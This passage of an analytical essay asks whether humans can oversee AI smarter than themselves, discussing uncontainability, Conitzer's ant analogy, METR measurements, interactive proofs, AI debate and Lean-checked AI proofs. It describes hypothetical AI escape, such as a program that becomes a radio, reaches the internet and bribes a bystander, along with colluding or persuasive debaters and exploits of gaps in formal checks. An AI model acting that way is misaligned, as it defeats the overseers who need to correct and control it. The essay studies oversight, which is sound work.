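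A strongly uncontainable agent knows facts that people do not, and uses them to form strategies that people could not recognise in advance as successful. It wins by means that people "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them". Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. But they would not see that a sketch of an air conditioner showed a good solution, because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

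In Yudkowsky's account, uncontainability depends on the domain. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a machine, however clever, has no surprising moves to make and can do no better than draw against someone who knows the basic strategy.

This points to the main weakness in the argument from human limits. According to step 3, humans are probably closed to *some* truths, but step 7 holds only if they are closed to the truths that oversight requires. Even if McGinn is right that people will never understand how brains produce consciousness, they could still judge a machine's plan for running a power grid, because the plan would not depend on that. Overseers also mostly need to know what a plan will do to people and whether they can undo it, rather than everything it rests on. The eleventh-century householder, for example, could switch the air conditioner on and feel the room get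 cooler.

The reply is that noughts and crosses is safe only while the player stays inside the game, and a plan may draw on any fact. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, escapes onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Every computer is part of the real world, so nobody can list in advance the facts that its plans might use. Trying out a plan does not always reveal its harms either. Manufacturers used CFCs in air conditioners for decades before chemists realised, in 1974, that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which nobody could have discovered by sitting in a cooled room.

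I think the reply shows that overseers could rarely be certain that a plan did not depend on truths they could not understand, but it does not show that many plans would. Some domains also leave little room for surprise. A passage Yampolskiy quotes gives the example of chemistry, which people know well enough to be confident that no agent could turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. Human psychology is much less reassuring because it is complicated and the tricks people have already found for exploiting it were often surprising.

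### Closure or missing knowledge?

The air conditioner is also a strange example of a limit on human understanding, because humans invented it. People in the eleventh century had the same kind of brain as their descendants who learned the physics, and a patient teacher could have taught it to them. They lacked the knowledge, but they were not cognitively closed to it in McGinn's sense.

This makes the problem less permanent, since an honest machine could explain the missing facts if people had time to learn them. But it also means that oversight could fail even if Deutsch is right that humans can understand anything. An overseer who has to approve a plan this week can't spend fifty years learning to understand it. If machines made discoveries much faster than people could learn them, people might never catch up, even if they could understand any single discovery.

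Yudkowsky's supporters can therefore make their case without comparing humans to chimpanzees. If nine or ten centuries of learning can produce an air conditioner that earlier people with the same brains could not judge, then a large enough lead in knowledge alone would let a machine produce things that we cannot judge. The comparison with apes does not help to answer how large that lead must be or how quickly it might appear, because those are questions about the speed of research and teaching.

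### Humans who serve ants

So far the worry has been that people could not tell a good plan from a bad one. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, asks whether they could even give a superintelligence sensible instructions. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, supposes that ants have somehow managed to align humans with their interests, meaning that the humans do what the ants want, by the ants' own concepts. He assumes that the humans obey. Then he describes seven versions of the arrangement, each as a short memoir by one of the humans:

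| What the humans do | What happens to the ants |
|---|---|
| Carry out familiar tasks, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | Disease destroys colonies, and the humans have no idea what to do |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters near colonies | The humans farm anteaters and release them beside the ants |
| Study the world, but help only in the old ways | The humans identify a deadly fungus and let it spread |
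| Give information, but never act | The ants learn where food is, but cannot grasp what a disease is |
| Take only actions that ants can recognise | The humans lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, so many colonies collapse |
| Do anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | The ants are safe on Earth, while humans spread through the galaxy to protect them |
| Do what a human council thinks the ants would want if they understood more | Some ants travel at nearly the speed of light, though the council disagreed about it |

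If the ants' understanding limits what the humans may do, the ants keep some control but die of a fungus that the humans could have treated. If the humans have more freedom, they may protect the ants or farm anteaters, and the ants cannot tell which. When the less able rule, they seem to lose either much of the help or much of the control. Even the rule about recognisable actions might not be safe. Conitzer suggests that the humans could lead ants towards anteaters to enjoy killing the anteaters at the last moment.

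However, the thought experiment also counts against step 7, which treats judging a plan and stopping it as the same thing. Ants can stop the antifungal by forbidding it, even though they do not understand it. People could likewise reject every plan they did not understand. They would lose whatever good those plans would have done, and a less scrupulous rival might not show the same restraint, but they would still be in control.

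The choice of ants as the less able party also matters a lot. Nobody can explain infection to an ant, but people can ask questions, and as Hanson said of goldfish, it matters whether a mind has a general language. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will surpass people, but not by very much, so that a talented person could almost follow it on any one topic after a lifetime of study. In that case people "could still usefully weigh in on decisions". He doubts this, partly because humans appeared so recently and partly because physicists still have little intuitive feel for quantum physics after a century. The second reason is weak, because physicists have the theory and use it successfully.

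Conitzer also suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind. It might be much better than people at engineering but worse at other things, and could still kill everyone by releasing a new organism. People could be capable of understanding such a plan and still find out about it too late.

### Judging the systems that exist now

Nobody has built a machine that surpasses people as far as people surpass ants, but capable systems are already becoming harder to judge. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According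 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months on METR's original chart. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended work.

This measure depends on people to do each task or estimate how long it would take, which gets harder as the tasks get longer. For some tasks no human tester succeeded, and METR had to use an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such uncertainties matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported ten hours could mean anywhere from about four to 23. The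 evidence that models are improving quickly is therefore much firmer than the evidence of exactly what they can do. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) had already warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

Work without a checkable answer is even harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Even so, newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

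None of this is evidence of closure. METR's staff could tell that the proposed tests were not useful, so in this case the people understood the work better than the machine did. But such judgements take expert time, and experts can disagree about what counts as good work.

Secrecy adds to the difficulty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unusual amount of access so that it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at both organisations who saw it remained significantly uncertain about how to put it together.

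## The case that humans can check what they do not fully understand

According to step 7 of the argument, people cannot judge, correct or stop a plan if they cannot grasp the truths on which it rests. But discovering a theory, understanding it, checking a calculation, and judging what a machine built with it would do to its surroundings are different abilities, and people often have some of them without the others. The chimpanzee comparison makes step 7 look obvious because a chimpanzee has none of these abilities when it comes to quantum theory.

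Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can check that 83 × 97 works, without knowing how someone found it. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials show that it helps, though nobody is sure how. Understanding something does not guarantee good judgement about it. The chemists who made CFCs understood them well but did not foresee that CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

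Overseers can leave discovery to the machine, but they need to check its claims and judge the effects of its plans. Step 7 is true only if doing this requires understanding what the machine understands.

### A proof that hides its reasons

Computer scientists have shown that, for some problems, people can check answers they do not fully understand. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a famous example in 1986 involving graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other.

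A prover can easily show that two graphs have the same structure by giving a relabelling that turns one into the other. Showing that they differ is harder, because the checker would seemingly have to try every relabelling, and a graph with only 20 dots has about 2.4 quintillion of them.

Suppose that one graph is a ring of six dots and the other is two separate triangles. Each has six dots and six lines, and every dot has two lines, so simple counting does not distinguish them. The prover says that they differ in structure, and the checker tests this in rounds:

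1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs.
2. The checker shuffles its labels at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The checker compares the answer with the coin.

If the graphs differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. Suppose instead that the prover is lying, and both graphs are the same ring of six dots, numbered differently. A shuffled copy of one could equally have come from the other, so the prover can only guess, however powerful it is. It passes each round with probability 1/2, and 20 rounds in a row with probability 1/2^20, or one in 1,048,576.

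The checker never learns how the prover tells the graphs apart. With six dots anyone can see the difference, but the checker's job is just as simple when the graphs have thousands of dots and the prover uses mathematics that no human could follow. So step 7 is false as a general rule. But the proof works only if the coin toss stays secret, because a prover who could see it with a hidden camera would pass every round.

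### Debate between machines

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed something similar for questions that people have to judge. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Their theorem, DEBATE = PSPACE, is about an idealised debate in which the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The judge is a computer that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. This judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. With a single adviser who only presents evidence, the same judge could settle only the questions whose answers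 have a short proof, like the factors of 8,051.

Chess shows why an opponent helps so much. Yampolskiy's program announced checkmate in 12 moves, which could leave a person with 177,147 lines of play to check. In a debate, a critic chooses the replies, so the judge follows only one line, of 12 moves and 11 replies, and sees whether it ends in checkmate. If the claim is true, the program wins whatever the critic chooses. If it is false, a perfect critic will find the defence. The proof of the theorem works in much the same way, because any PSPACE question can be turned into a game like this.

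The theorem assumes a judge who never misjudges the final position. A human judge would have to get that last, small question right and resist a debater who was more persuasive than truthful. The two debaters would also have to be real opponents, since a critic that colluded with the other side would not expose its errors. For arguments in ordinary language, *AI safety via debate* describes the method as only a proposal. Its one experiment used a program as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The program was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them. This is encouraging, but the experiment did not test whether a human judge could resist flattery or intimidation.

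Perfect play also demands a lot of the debaters. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original version of debate assumes the honest side can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. For a problem of size 100, that could mean 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. Their protocols require the honest side to simulate only polynomially many steps, perhaps 100^2 (10,000), even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

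A dishonest debater can still hide an error where neither side can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Exactly one of these statements is false. The honest opponent can quickly test whether the number is prime and show that it is not, but the test does not reveal a factor, so the opponent would have to search for one to find the false statement. The judge could also run the test in this case, but most questions have no such shortcut.

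In the newer protocol, one debater, the prover, still splits the problem into parts, but the other, the estimator, now gives a probability that each part is right instead of having to find the faulty one. The prover can challenge any of these probabilities as too high or too low. If one of a hundred parts is wrong and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 99 percent chance of being right. The prover gains nothing by challenging these estimates, because it doesn't know where the error is either. Together, the estimates imply one expected error, so an argument that needs every part to be right fails.

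This protects the estimator but puts honest provers at some disadvantage, because the guarantee applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change when the probabilities change slightly. A sound argument that depends on a long chain of delicate steps may not qualify, and nobody knows how many important arguments are stable.

### What happened in mathematics in 2026

Debate is still mostly theory, but in 2026 mathematicians received many results that they could check much faster than they could understand. They relied on formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, most often with a programming language called Lean.

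On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. About 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three did. Three withdrawals are too few to show how much safer the manuscripts with Lean code are, but a sign error is the kind of mistake that a proof checker catches.

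People can check such code without following the mathematics. In *After the heroes* (2026), McBurnett says he tested all of OpenAI's formal proofs for internal consistency, "not that I understood any of them". But someone still has to find out what the code proves. Xena, a blog about Lean, counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

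The most extreme case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude and released on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and the positions of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code that humans have ever written.

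*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers certified the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The volunteers ran these checkers on an inert copy in case the original code was malicious. These precautions would work as well for a proof from an untrusted machine as for one from a trusted colleague.

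Almost nobody claims to understand the result. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) said that no human could reasonably claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. Later the same day, the Lean and Mathlib communities said they were fully confident in the proof.

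The obstacle seems to be mainly length. Alpöge released no version of the proof in ordinary language. He said that one would run to 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He also guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between existing areas. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search and writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. If that is right, mathematicians are limited by how much they can take in. Nothing so far suggests that the proof contains a concept that no human could form.

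Many mathematicians were already unhappy about being handed answers. In September, Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) presented a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that understanding is what matters, but argued that what counts as understanding changes. For example, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb.

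De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, question whether a proof that nobody can follow serves the purpose of a proof. An ordinary proof lets readers see for themselves that a theorem is true, whereas with the Riemann proof they have to trust the checking software. This matters a great deal to mathematics, but less to oversight. An engineer who needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on several independent checkers, which may be safer than relying on a tired human referee.

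### Studying the machine itself

Unlike chimpanzees, who did not build human brains and cannot look inside them, people choose what an AI system trains on and what it is rewarded for. They can also copy the system, run it thousands of times on slightly different questions and examine the numbers inside it. This lets them try to extract knowledge that the system contains and people lack.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts, and kept those that human games did not seem to contain and that another neural network could learn from examples. Then they gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. The players first tried to solve some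 positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The selection of concepts matters more for the argument from human limits. The researchers discarded concepts that another network could not learn, which removed many of the hardest ones before any grandmaster saw a position. They showed that some of AlphaZero's extra knowledge can be taught to people who have spent their lives on chess, but their conclusion that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp" is too broad.

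The result is still better than we would expect from the chimpanzee comparison, because a chimpanzee could not find a concept in a physicist's brain and turn it into a lesson.

### When there is no exact statement to check

A proof checker depends on someone first writing down exactly what to prove, and this is easy to get wrong. Xena gives a short piece of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the code's version is false, because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. An expert would spot this quickly. But stating the classification of the finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

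"This plan is good for people" is much harder to check, because nobody has an exact definition of "good for people" and people disagree about what it should include. Engineers can prove narrower statements, such as that a program never writes to a certain file, but these proofs hold only within a mathematical model of the computer. The hypothetical program that turned its transistors into a radio would not break a rule that mentioned only files. A cognitively uncontainable machine would look for such gaps between the model and the world.

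Without a formal check, people have to rely on judgement. A debate can narrow the question they have to judge, but the last question may still be whether some effect on people would be good or bad. No proof checker can settle that. They may also have no independent way to find out whether they judged correctly, whereas the graph checker can compare every answer with the coin toss.

Repetition helps less when people judge plans than it does with graphs. Repeating the graph check can make the chance of error as small as desired, because every round uses a new coin toss. If three people each judged plans correctly 80 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90 percent of the time. But people in the same field often miss the same errors, and training a machine to persuade them would reward it for finding an argument that fooled all three.
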